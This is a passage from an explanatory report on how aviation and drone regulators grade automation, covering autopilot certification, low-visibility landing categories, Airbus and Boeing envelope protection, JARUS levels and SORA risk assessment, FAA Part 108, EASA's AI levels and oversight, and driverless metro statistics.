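| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but some objectives also become more demanding. At Level C, tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome.

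An assurance level doesn't depend on how much the software does alone. A screen that shows pilots a false horizon could be as dangerous as an autopilot that steers wrongly, so its software may need Level A even though it never moves a control. Level A shows that the manufacturer looked for errors as thoroughly as the standard requires, but it doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

### Disconnecting and overriding the autopilot

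A separate rule, section 25.1329, governs what an autopilot may do to the aircraft and to its pilots. eCFR's *Flight guidance system* requires each pilot to have a quick-disconnect button on the control wheel or its equivalent. FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which explains how to comply, adds that pilots should be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting their grip. Pulling a circuit breaker does not count as an alternative way to disconnect.

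Pilots can also override the autopilot by pushing or pulling on the controls. On many aircraft, a firm push disconnects it. The FAA has found about 25 pounds of force suitable on some types, enough that a pilot who bumps the control column while getting into the seat won't disconnect the autopilot. Other autopilots stay engaged, but the override must not create a hazard. For example, the automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to relieve the force on the controls, should not work against the pilot, because the aircraft could then pitch violently when the pilot lets go.

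When an autopilot disconnects and hands control to the pilots in normal conditions, it must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. In rare conditions, such as severe icing, the disturbance may be larger, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, strength or alertness. Both pilots must receive a visual and audible warning that the autopilot has disconnected.

An earlier warning may matter more, because an autopilot can hide a growing problem by applying more and more control until it reaches its limit, then disconnect and leave the pilots with an aircraft that is hard to fly. Under the heading "bark before bite", the FAA asks for an alert before that point.

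### How low the autopilot may fly

An autopilot may not put hazardous loads on the aircraft or take it dangerously off its path, even when it malfunctions. The rule assumes that a pilot starts to correct the problem within a reasonable time, so flight tests have to specify that time. Engineers simulate the fault, and once the pilot recognises it, the pilot waits before acting:

- three seconds in climb, cruise or descent
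- one second during manoeuvres or an approach
- no time in the last 80 feet or so before landing, where the FAA assumes that the pilot reacts at once.

Pilots also need time to recognize a fault, normally at least a second if it is sudden. A slow sideways drift in cruise may go unnoticed for much longer. Later evidence from cockpits addresses whether pilots on ordinary flights react as quickly as these tests assume.

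The height an aircraft loses before it recovers from an autopilot failure helps determine how low the autopilot may be used. On an approach without vertical guidance, an autopilot that lacks protection against its own failures typically has a minimum height of 50 feet or twice the height loss, whichever is greater. A loss of 40 feet would mean a minimum of 80 feet, and a loss of 20 feet would mean a minimum of 50. On an approach with vertical guidance, the aircraft's path after the failure must stay above an imaginary slope that rises one foot for every 29 feet of distance.

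Operating rules also limit how airlines use autopilots. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) prohibits using an autopilot more than 50 feet below the height at which the pilots must decide whether to land, with some exceptions. According to FAA's *N 8900.252*, an airline's authorisation lists its approved aircraft and equipment with the minimum height for each phase of flight.

An autopilot that lands the aircraft needs a minimum use height of zero. An older FAA amendment allowed autopilot use down to touchdown if, among other conditions, the flight manual listed no loss of altitude for a malfunction during the approach, so permission depended partly on what happened when the autopilot failed.

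### Automatic landing: a scale for visibility

Low-visibility landing does have a graded scale, with three categories. Each combines a decision height, at which pilots must climb away if they can't see enough to land, with a runway visual range, the distance at which a pilot on the runway can see its markings or lights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, sets the standard limits, and national limits differ slightly.

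| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 200 feet (60 metres) | At least 550 metres |
| II | Below 200 feet, but at least 100 feet (30 metres) | At least 300 metres |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 300 metres, or no limit |

The categories describe how little the pilots can see, so they are not autonomy grades. An autopilot can land an aircraft in clear weather, and pilots can land by hand in Category III weather with a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of them.

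The FAA dropped Category III's three subdivisions, IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, in 2011, according to its *AC 120-118* (2018). An approach chart now gives only the lowest visibility for the runway, such as 600 feet (about 180 metres), and each airline checks this against its own authorisation. The FAA has therefore replaced some of the steps with specific limits even on its one graded scale.

### Fail-passive and fail-operational equipment

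The minimum decision height depends largely on what happens when part of the landing system fails. A fail-passive system disconnects without significantly changing the aircraft's path, but it no longer lands the aircraft. A fail-operational system can complete the landing after any single failure, usually because it has spare channels.

A fail-operational system also has an alert height. The Uruguayan regulator, DINACIA, defines this as the height above which the crew would abandon a Category III approach if a redundant part failed. If the failure happens below that height, the remaining parts can finish the landing. Suppose two aircraft approach in fog, one with a fail-passive system and a decision height of 50 feet, the other with a fail-operational system and an alert height of 200 feet.

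| Where a channel fails | Fail-passive aircraft | Fail-operational aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | The pilots climb away | The pilots climb away |
| 100 feet | The pilots climb away | The other channels continue the landing |
| 30 feet | A pilot who can see the runway lands by hand, or climbs away | The other channels complete the landing |

Pilots of a fail-passive aircraft need to see the runway because they might have to land by hand. Pilots of a fail-operational aircraft may not need a decision height. Both systems do the same work when nothing fails, so a scale based on how much of the landing the machine performs would give them the same grade.

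When manufacturers design an aircraft for Category III weather, the FAA generally expects them to treat that weather as certain in their calculations, so they can't use the rarity of thick fog to excuse a weak landing system. They must also show that the system copes with wind, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* includes wind models for simulating large numbers of landings.

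### Approval for the aircraft, the runway and the crew

An aircraft that can land itself still needs a suitable runway and qualified people. A Category III landing depends on several approvals:

- The aircraft's landing system must meet standards for accuracy and for behaviour after a failure.
- The runway needs suitable lights, visibility measurements and a reliable guidance signal. Airport staff also keep vehicles and other aircraft out of areas where they could distort the signal.
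- The pilots need training and checks, which differ for automatic and manual systems.
- The airline needs its own authorisation, with a maintenance programme and a demonstration that it can use the system in service. It must also keep track of unsatisfactory approaches.

The lowest approval among the aircraft, crew and runway sets the limit. A Category III aircraft with a Category III crew still has to observe Category I limits on a Category I runway. *Standards Document All Weather Operations Low Visibility Ops* (2025), from Fiji's regulator, CAAF, covers the airport as well as the aircraft and crew, and includes guidance on the facilities that the airport's country must provide. Similarly, a GoA4 train alone doesn't make a railway line GoA4, but aviation lists the requirements separately instead of combining them into a grade.

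### Airbus and Boeing: who has the last word

Computers can restrict what pilots do even when the autopilot is off. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it flies safely. Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed those limits.

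| | Airbus, since the A320 | Boeing, on the 777 and 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of limit | Hard: the pilot cannot exceed it while the protections work normally | Soft: the pilot can exceed it by using more force |
| Steep turns | The computers stop the bank at 67 degrees | Past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back |
| Flying too slowly | The computers keep the wing below its stalling angle even if the pilot pulls fully back | The control column becomes much harder to pull |
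| Pulling up sharply | The computers limit the load to 2.5 times gravity | The pilot can exceed that load |

The Airbus bank limit follows from the aircraft's load limit. In a level turn, the load on the aircraft, in multiples of gravity, is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a turn at 67 degrees produces about 2.5 times gravity. Airliners must normally withstand that load without permanent damage.

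Airbus argues that hard limits help pilots use the aircraft's full safe performance in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers will hold the aircraft to the steepest safe climb. Without these limits, the pilot might pull too gently for fear of stalling, or pull too hard and stall.

Boeing gives the pilot final authority because designers can't foresee every emergency. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times its maximum expected load before it breaks, so an aircraft designed for 2.5 times gravity must withstand 3.75. A pilot about to hit a mountain might reasonably accept bending a wing to avoid it. Exceeding the limit takes extra force on the controls, so a pilot is unlikely to do it by accident.

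The Airbus argument is stronger for stalls, because pulling past the stalling angle loses lift and rarely helps. Boeing's is stronger for structural loads, where some margin exists beyond the limit. Accident rates can't easily settle the dispute, since the two fleets also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

Hard limits also depend on working sensors. If an Airbus loses reliable information about its speed or angle, its computers drop some of the protections and give the pilot more direct control. Pilots can also cause this change by switching off certain computers, but they may not have time in an emergency. The FAA's 2024 rule requires the aircraft to alert its crew whenever such a change significantly affects how it handles. It also requires that the flight controls not hinder recovery from any attitude. The rule does not specify whether limits should be hard or soft.

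Flight-envelope protection is hard to place on any autonomy scale. A pilot flying an Airbus by hand is steering, which suggests a low grade, but the computers can block a command, which belongs near the top of the ten-step scale.

### The pilot in command

Under section 91.3 of the US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the "final authority" on its operation. ICAO's rules also give the pilot in command final authority. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the US rule lets the pilot break the flight rules as far as necessary, but the pilot must send the FAA a written report if asked.

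This authority doesn't depend on how much the autopilot does. A captain who watches an automatic landing is as responsible as one who lands by hand, just as a ship under the MASS Code has a human master in every mode of operation.

Legal authority also doesn't guarantee physical control. An Airbus captain has the same legal authority as a Boeing captain but can't bank past 67 degrees while the protections are working. The law determines who decides where the aircraft goes and who is responsible for it, while the certification rules cover the limits of the controls.

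### Permission for a function, and its weak point

Aviation regulators approve autopilots for specific uses rather than approving "a Level 4 aircraft". They might permit a particular autopilot to land a particular type of aircraft, on suitably equipped runways, in a visual range of at least 180 metres, with a trained crew. The amount of evidence they require depends on the harm that a failure could do in those conditions. This takes more work than assigning a grade, but it lets an airline use an excellent landing system without anyone having to claim that the whole aircraft is autonomous.

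The weak point in the calculation is its assumption about pilots. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. Manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and responding doesn't overload them. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing. It never causes a crash if pilots always respond correctly, but if they mishandle it one time in a hundred, it causes a crash every 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. Following a 2020 act of Congress, the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures.

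## Civil drones: automation rated by function, permission given by risk

A small drone flying the same programmed route is equally automated over an empty field and a crowded square, but a crash in the square could kill somebody. Drone regulators therefore decide separately how automated a flight is and whether to allow it. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from aviation authorities, has published a scale for rating automation and a risk assessment, called SORA, for deciding on permission.

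### Six levels, one function at a time

*JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) sets out the levels. The table follows the summary in EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, which uses speed control as an example.

| Level | What the person must do | Speed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | Everything | Pilot sets the throttle without an airspeed reading |
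| 1, assisted operation | Perform the function, with some help | Pilot sets the throttle and sees the airspeed and its limits |
| 2, task reduction | Lead, while sharing control and monitoring | Pilot chooses the airspeed and the machine sets the throttle |
| 3, supervised automation | Watch continuously and intervene if needed | Machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot watches |
| 4, manage by exception | Stay available and respond to alerts | Machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches a limit |
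| 5, full automation | Give general instructions, usually before the flight | Nobody monitors or adjusts the airspeed |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for staffing, because a pilot who only has to answer alerts could look after several drones. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) suggests counting a system's takeover requests per hour. If each of 20 drones makes one request every ten hours, their pilot will receive about two an hour, which is manageable unless both come at once.

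JARUS rates each function separately because engineers automate functions rather than whole systems. A drone in "follow-me" mode, for example, might track a hiker by itself but rely on the hiker to keep it away from trees. JARUS warns that a single level for the whole drone would oversimplify this. It also expects that some functions, such as responsibility for safety, may never become fully autonomous.

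It does suggest combining levels for one purpose: deciding which aircraft can share a piece of airspace. Aircraft would fall into three groups, "legacy" (Levels 0 to 2), "machine-aided" (3 and 4) and "automated" (5). Only functions needed to fit in with other traffic, such as keeping clear of other aircraft, would count, so a drone that films without any help could still be in the legacy group.

### What the EU calls an autonomous operation

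EU drone law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene in the management of the flight. A drone that takes off, delivers a parcel and returns by itself is therefore not autonomous if a pilot can still order it to turn back. The definition is close to Level 5, where a person normally has no means of intervening.

Whether an autonomous operation is legal depends on which of three categories the flight belongs to:

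- In the "open" category, operators need no permission in advance. The pilot must be able to keep control of the drone, which rules out autonomous operations.
- In the "specific" category, most operators need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and it can cover an autonomous operation.
- The "certified" category includes flights that carry people. The law allows autonomous operations here too, but demands evidence much like that for crewed aircraft.

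### The objection that "levels of autonomy" make no sense

In *Coming to Terms*, an article for vertical-flight engineers, Newman (2020) argues that autonomy has no levels. Either somebody supervises a task or nobody does, so "supervised autonomy" is an oxymoron, and what people call partial autonomy is a mixture of supervised and unsupervised tasks. Developers create automation, but users grant autonomy when they trust the machine enough to stop supervising it. Autonomy is therefore not a property of the machine, and the same drone might be autonomous on a calm day and supervised in a storm.

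Newman is content with "levels of automation", which is what JARUS has. The FAA holds a similar view. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) applies automation to specific tasks and considers terms such as "autonomous aircraft" too broad for setting requirements. It sorts automated tasks into four categories:

- Assistive automation helps the pilot perform the task.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it.
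- Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it works, but the pilot can also perform the task.
- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task.

Rating functions separately answers the complaint about partial autonomy, but it does not settle what to call a flight whose pilot could intervene but has stopped watching. Newman would call the flight autonomous, but it would not count as autonomous under EU law. JARUS would probably put the functions at Level 4 if the designers intended the pilot to wait for alerts. The EU's test is the easiest to apply in advance, because an inspector can check whether the pilot has a working control but not whether the pilot will pay attention during the flight.

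### How SORA decides whether a drone may fly

SORA stands for specific operations risk assessment. JARUS published the original text of the current edition as *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), and the EU's version is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA is meant to ensure that drones pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. That means fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It also means fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots keep their own aircraft clear of others, and fewer than one per billion where controllers separate them.

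The assessment has ten steps:

1. The operator describes the flight, including the airspace it will use and a buffer on the ground around it.
2. The drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath it give a ground risk class from 1 to 10.
3. Measures that protect people on the ground can lower this class. One point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. A flight that remains above 7 belongs in the certified category.
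4. The type of airspace gives an air risk class from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft there.
5. Limits on where and when the drone flies can lower the air risk class.
6. The remaining air risk determines how well the operator must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft.
7. The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.
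8. The operator works out how reliably the drone must stay out of neighbouring areas.
9. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, training and procedures.
10. The operator submits the evidence to the national authority.

Step 7 uses this table:

| Air risk class | Ground risk 2 or lower | Ground risk 3 | Ground risk 4 | Ground risk 5 | Ground risk 6 | Ground risk 7 |
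|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The worse of the two risks largely determines the result. An operator can't make up for flying over a crowd by choosing empty airspace.

A SAIL is an assurance level, like those for airliner software, but it depends on the whole flight rather than on one failure condition. Each objective can apply at low, medium or high robustness. In general, the operator declares compliance at the low level, backs the declaration with evidence at the medium level, and has the authority or its delegate verify it at the high level. Robustness also depends on how good the safety measure is, and the overall level is the lower of the levels reached by the measure and by the proof of compliance. An excellent parachute supported only by a declaration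 therefore has low robustness.

### One delivery flight, with numbers

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. Its drone is 2 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies out of the pilot's sight for most of the journey. The size, speed and population density give a ground risk class of 6. Assume that the airspace starts in class c.

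Without any safety measures, the flight would be at SAIL V. The company has three ways to reduce this:

- Most residents are indoors and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof, which takes one point off the ground risk.
- A parachute of medium robustness takes off another point.
- The company flies only on routes and at times when crewed aircraft are rare, and the authority accepts air risk class b.

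| | No measures | Shelter and parachute | All three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and air risk | 6, c | 4, c | 4, b |
| SAIL | V | IV | III |
| Objectives at high robustness | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| Objectives at low robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Objectives with no proof required | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence for the drone's design | EASA type certificate | EASA design verification report | Designer's statement, if the authority accepts it |

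The measures depend on one another. Without the parachute, the ground risk would be 5, and the restrictions on routes and times would not lower the SAIL, because air risk classes a, b and c all give SAIL IV at that ground risk.

The company also has to consider where a runaway drone might crash. It looks at the area within 5.4 kilometres, the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed. For this step it uses the average population density rather than the highest, since a runaway drone could go in any direction. If the average is 3,000 people per square kilometre and there is no large crowd nearby, the system that keeps the drone within its operating area needs only low robustness.

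An outdoor concert with 60,000 people within a kilometre would raise that requirement to medium. At SAIL II it would be high, because a lower SAIL allows more frequent losses of control, which call for a more reliable way of stopping the drone.

### Where automation raises or lowers the demands

The company never had to enter an automation level. If the pilot chose the drone's speed (Level 2) instead of leaving it to software (Level 4), the flight would still be at SAIL III. But automation can increase or reduce what the company has to prove.

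The company faces stricter requirements if it replaces human observers. Observers posted along the route, each able to see the drone and warn the pilot within 15 seconds, could be enough to lower the air risk from class c to class b. They would also count as an acceptable way of avoiding collisions. Without them, the company must show that it can detect and avoid aircraft by other means, with low robustness in class b, medium in c and high in d. In class b, the response to an approaching aircraft may be as simple as a rapid descent.

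New technology can raise the demands too. Operators at SAIL II don't normally have to prove that designers considered system safety and reliability, but EASA has further guidance for novel or complex designs with very little operating experience.

Regulators can also require automation. From SAIL III upwards, the drone must automatically protect itself against pilot errors that would take it outside its flight envelope, and the required robustness rises with the SAIL. Regulators therefore want more of this automation on riskier flights, where a law that granted permission by autonomy grade would probably restrict it.

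SORA suits autonomous operations less well. It accepts that automation may allow flights with no possibility of intervention, yet it defines a flight as "in control" when the remote crew can manage the situation. Under a literal reading of that definition, an autonomous flight would never be in control. Authorities presumably have to ask instead whether the drone can manage the situation.

The method is also hard to use. Many applications contain errors or omissions, mostly because operators misunderstand the regulations or SORA itself, according to EASA's *The Innovative Air Mobility Hub eSORA User Guide* (2025). National authorities then spend a lot of time advising operators. EASA has built an online tool that does many of the calculations.

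### The United States: from pilot to operator

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published Part 108, its proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Until such a rule is in force, companies need individual exemptions or waivers for these flights.

Under the proposal, responsibility for safety would move from an individual pilot to the operator, usually a company. Nobody would need a pilot's certificate. The operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who is in charge of all its flights, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and step in when necessary. This suits a fleet flown by software, because no individual steers any of the drones. In the EU, the operator is also responsible for safe operation, but each flight still has one remote pilot in command.

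The most disputed part is who gives way. Most countries require drones within the pilot's sight to yield to all other aircraft. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that under the proposed Part 108, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. The proposal would make drones easier to design, because they can detect a broadcast more easily than an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. But the pilot of that aircraft would have to spot and avoid something perhaps 2 metres wide.

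The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to help emergency services, infrastructure inspectors and delivery companies, but thinks the safety arrangements will determine whether the United States leads in autonomous aviation.

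The final rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* see it as only a starting point for large-scale commercial flights.

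## Europe's aviation levels for AI: a scale joined to severity of failure

EASA certified autopilots for years without grading them, and introduced a scale only for artificial intelligence. With conventional software, an engineer can trace each line of code to a requirement and check that the line meets it. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code that defines what a runway looks like. Its behaviour comes from many numbers that training adjusted to fit example images. In *Concept Paper*, EASA's guidance of March 2024, Soudain concludes that existing methods of checking software development do not cover learning.

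EASA based its levels on industry forecasts. Most companies planned to start with AI that assists people, then move to AI that works alongside them, and finally to AI that works more independently. EASA turned these stages into Levels 1, 2 and 3. The Defense Science Board had criticised the American armed forces for using levels as milestones in this way, though EASA uses its levels to decide what evidence a developer must provide.

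### Evidence for a system that learns

EASA calls its new requirements "learning assurance". They move much of the checking from the code to the data. Soudain shows how this could work for a landing aid from the company Daedalean, which uses a camera and a neural network to locate the runway in daylight:

1. The developer defines the operational design domain (ODD). For the landing aid, this includes altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, as well as the brightness and contrast of the image.
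2. People mark the four corners of the runway in each image, and others check their work.
3. A separate group prepares the test images, which must include runways that the network did not see in training.
4. The developer trains the network several times on different parts of the data, to check that the result doesn't depend on a few images.
5. Engineers transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

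Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

The hardest part is showing that the tests cover the whole ODD. EASA suggests dividing it into small blocks and checking the data in each. Splitting each of the landing aid's eight conditions into ten ranges would create 100 million blocks. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls evidence of full coverage a significant engineering hurdle.

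*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can show that a neural network is correct for every possible input. Some researchers use mathematical proof instead, and have proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

### From Level 0 to Level 3B

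EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue covers Level 3, which EASA had deferred in the 2024 edition. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new issue's opening chapters, describes four levels with sub-levels. The table combines that account with the more detailed tests in the 2024 edition.

| Level | What the AI does | What separates it from the level below | Example |
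|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Lowest level | Software processes sensor data that no user sees directly |
| 1A | Gives a person better information | A user deals with the AI directly | A display marks the runway |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | The AI supports a decision | The AI suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
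| 2A | Makes or carries out decisions, while a person can check each one and intervene | The AI acts automatically | The AI continues a landing unless the pilot overrules it |
| 2B | Shares a goal with a person and makes some decisions by itself | The person gives up part of the authority | A virtual co-pilot agrees with the pilot on who does what |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions, while a person can step in after an alert | The person can no longer intervene in every decision | One operator oversees a fleet of drones |
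| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions without a person | Nobody can intervene | An aircraft flies with nobody overseeing it |

EASA based the scheme on the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues. Level 1A covers acquiring and analysing information, Level 1B covers decision support, and the higher levels cover deciding and acting.

Levels 2A and 2B are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose an AI controls an aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot controls its attitude. At Level 2A, the designers fix this division of control in advance. At Level 2B, the pilot and the AI can change it on the way down, so each needs up-to-date information about what the other is doing.

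The line between Levels 1B and 2A is also unclear in the 2024 edition. Soudain states that automatic action can occur at Level 1 without affecting the classification, but also places the automatic execution of a pilot's decision at Level 2A. An AI that tunes the radio after the pilot accepts its suggested frequency could therefore fit either level. A developer in doubt must choose the higher one.

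EASA gives a system one level for the whole flight, based on the most autonomous thing it can do. A virtual co-pilot that usually just displays information, but can share decisions in an emergency, is always at Level 2B. JARUS, by contrast, rates drone functions separately, and IMO lets a ship change its mode of operation during a voyage. EASA's approach shows less about what the system is doing at any moment, but gives the developer one stable set of requirements.

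An AI level is also a poor guide to how automated a flight is, because EASA grades only the systems that use AI. A conventional autopilot that lands an airliner has no AI level, while a neural network that only highlights the runway is at Level 1A. *Automation roadmap*, from the EU's air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, notes that engineers can automate simple tasks to a high degree without AI.

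### How the level and the assurance level combine

The 2024 edition has about 130 objectives, and a developer's obligations depend on two classifications. The AI level determines which objectives apply. Some apply from Level 1A upwards, others from 1B or 2A, and some only at 2B. The assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure could be, determines whether the developer must meet an objective with an independent check, must meet it without one, or may choose whether to meet it.

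As with conventional software, a display can be more critical than a system that acts by itself. A critical Level 1A display would need stronger evidence that its network works than a Level 2B assistant with trivial tasks would, but the assistant would need more evidence about how it communicates and shares tasks with people.

The severity of a possible failure also limits which AI components EASA will accept. In 2024 EASA said it would initially not accept AI components with any part at assurance level A or B, the levels normally required when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, in which a network finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only Level D. These limits apply even if the AI only advises, so a low AI level does not exempt a component from them.

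### One runway detector at two levels

The same network can be subject to different requirements, as in Daedalean's landing aid. The first version shows the pilot where the runway is and how far the aircraft has drifted from the correct path. The second sends that information to the autopilot.

| | Display for the pilot | Link to the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Locates the runway | Locates the runway |
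| Who steers | The pilot | The autopilot |
| AI level | 1A | Probably 2 or higher |
| Worst failure to consider | Hazardous | More severe than hazardous, so catastrophic |
| Assurance level that normally follows | B | A |

Suppose the network places the runway 30 metres too far to the left. If the position is only shown on a display, a pilot landing in daylight can look out of the window and ignore it. An autopilot using the same wrong position would steer the aircraft towards it until the pilot noticed and took over.

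In this example the AI level and the severity rise together, but the display alone could be too critical for EASA's 2024 limit. To get it approved, the developer would have to design the rest of the system so that an error by the network could not have such serious effects. For instance, a conventional program might compare the network's result with satellite positioning and blank the display if the two disagree.

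### Oversight at Level 3

At Levels 1 and 2, the person using the AI remains accountable for the operation, as they are today. EASA expects Level 3 to require new thinking about accountability because the AI has full authority. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

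Proposed Issue 03 contains two forms of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*:

- Under remote oversight, a person somewhere else intervenes when the system raises an alert.
- Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" does the job of an attentive human supervisor.

Remote oversight depends on the AI, or a monitor attached to it, detecting a problem. An AI that confidently mistakes a road for a runway might never raise an alert. Delegated oversight could catch that error if the second system used different sensors and methods, but both systems might make the same mistake if they learned from similar images.

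EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI. Remote oversight fits this requirement fairly easily, since a person can still intervene. A program that imitates a supervisor is harder to count as human oversight, unless people set its limits and review what it does. The MASS Code also allows software to supervise a ship's functions, but still requires a human master who can intervene.

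### Credit for a net safety benefit

Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Under Proposed Issue 03, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures and could not take a system below a fixed minimum. A special EASA board would judge each case.

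An AI that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of a runway would normally need Level C if its false alarms could cause major failures. Meeting that standard might cost so much that airlines would fly without any warning, which could be more dangerous than flying with an imperfect one. Reducing the requirement to Level D might then save lives, but it could also be a large concession, because Level D requires far less evidence.

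Demonstrating the benefit is difficult because the developer has to do it before the system has much experience in service. EASA would let developers collect evidence in "shadow operations", where the AI runs on real flights without affecting them. This could show how often the warning would have been right, but not how pilots would have reacted to it. A pilot who trusts the warning might pay less attention to the remaining runway, which would reduce the benefit.

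### The legal position

The concept papers are not law, and the levels are not yet binding. But EASA has already applied its earlier papers to particular certification projects through special conditions, according to its 2023 roadmap.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that aviation rules take those requirements into account. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the notice prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2.

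Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from pilot licensing to ground handling.

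How much the law would have to change depends partly on the AI level. Soudain expects that Levels 1A to 2A will need no change to the EU rules for certifying aircraft, while Level 2B may require some. Level 3 would conflict with the maintenance rules, under which a person signs off each completed task and releases the aircraft to service. An AI that inspected aircraft and withdrew only those it found unsafe would reverse that principle.

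EASA is behind its original schedule. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported plans for guidance on Level 2 in 2022 and Level 3 in 2024. Both came about two years late. The plan also called for final rules for Levels 1 and 2 by 2026 and for Level 3 by 2028.

### The American alternative and the limits of the levels

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has no comparable scale. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. EASA made a similar distinction in 2024 by covering only models that developers freeze before approval.

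The two regulators differ more in how they describe AI. The FAA advises against treating it as a person, while EASA uses "teaming" and "shared situation awareness" to define Level 2B. Soudain acknowledges that an AI system has no awareness and says the term is for ease of reading. The FAA's wording makes it clearer that people remain responsible, but EASA's draws attention to how a pilot and a machine coordinate, which the Defense Science Board thought designers neglected.

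Researchers discussing EASA's guidance have focused more on the difficulty of producing the evidence than on the levels themselves. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) does not dispute the scheme, but points out that the levels describe how people and AI share authority, not how AI contributes to each piece of work or what justifies accepting the result. For example, an engineer might use AI to draft a test, write part of a program and check a calculation, and make every final decision. All three uses could be at Level 1, although an error in the test might be much harder to notice than an error in the calculation.

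## Whether higher grades bring safer and better service: the record of driverless metros

Driverless metros have carried passengers since 1981, so they provide decades of evidence on how a system performs at the highest grade of automation. Their record is good, but a city that removes the driver usually buys new signalling, new trains and platform doors at about the same time, and any of these could explain an improvement in safety or service.

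### More than 2,200 kilometres without drivers

UITP counts only lines at GoA4, the grade that needs no staff on the train.

| Date of count | Length | Lines | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 789 km | 53 | 36 |
| End of 2018 | 1,026 km | 64 | 42 |
| End of 2020 | More than 1,350 km | 80 | 48 |
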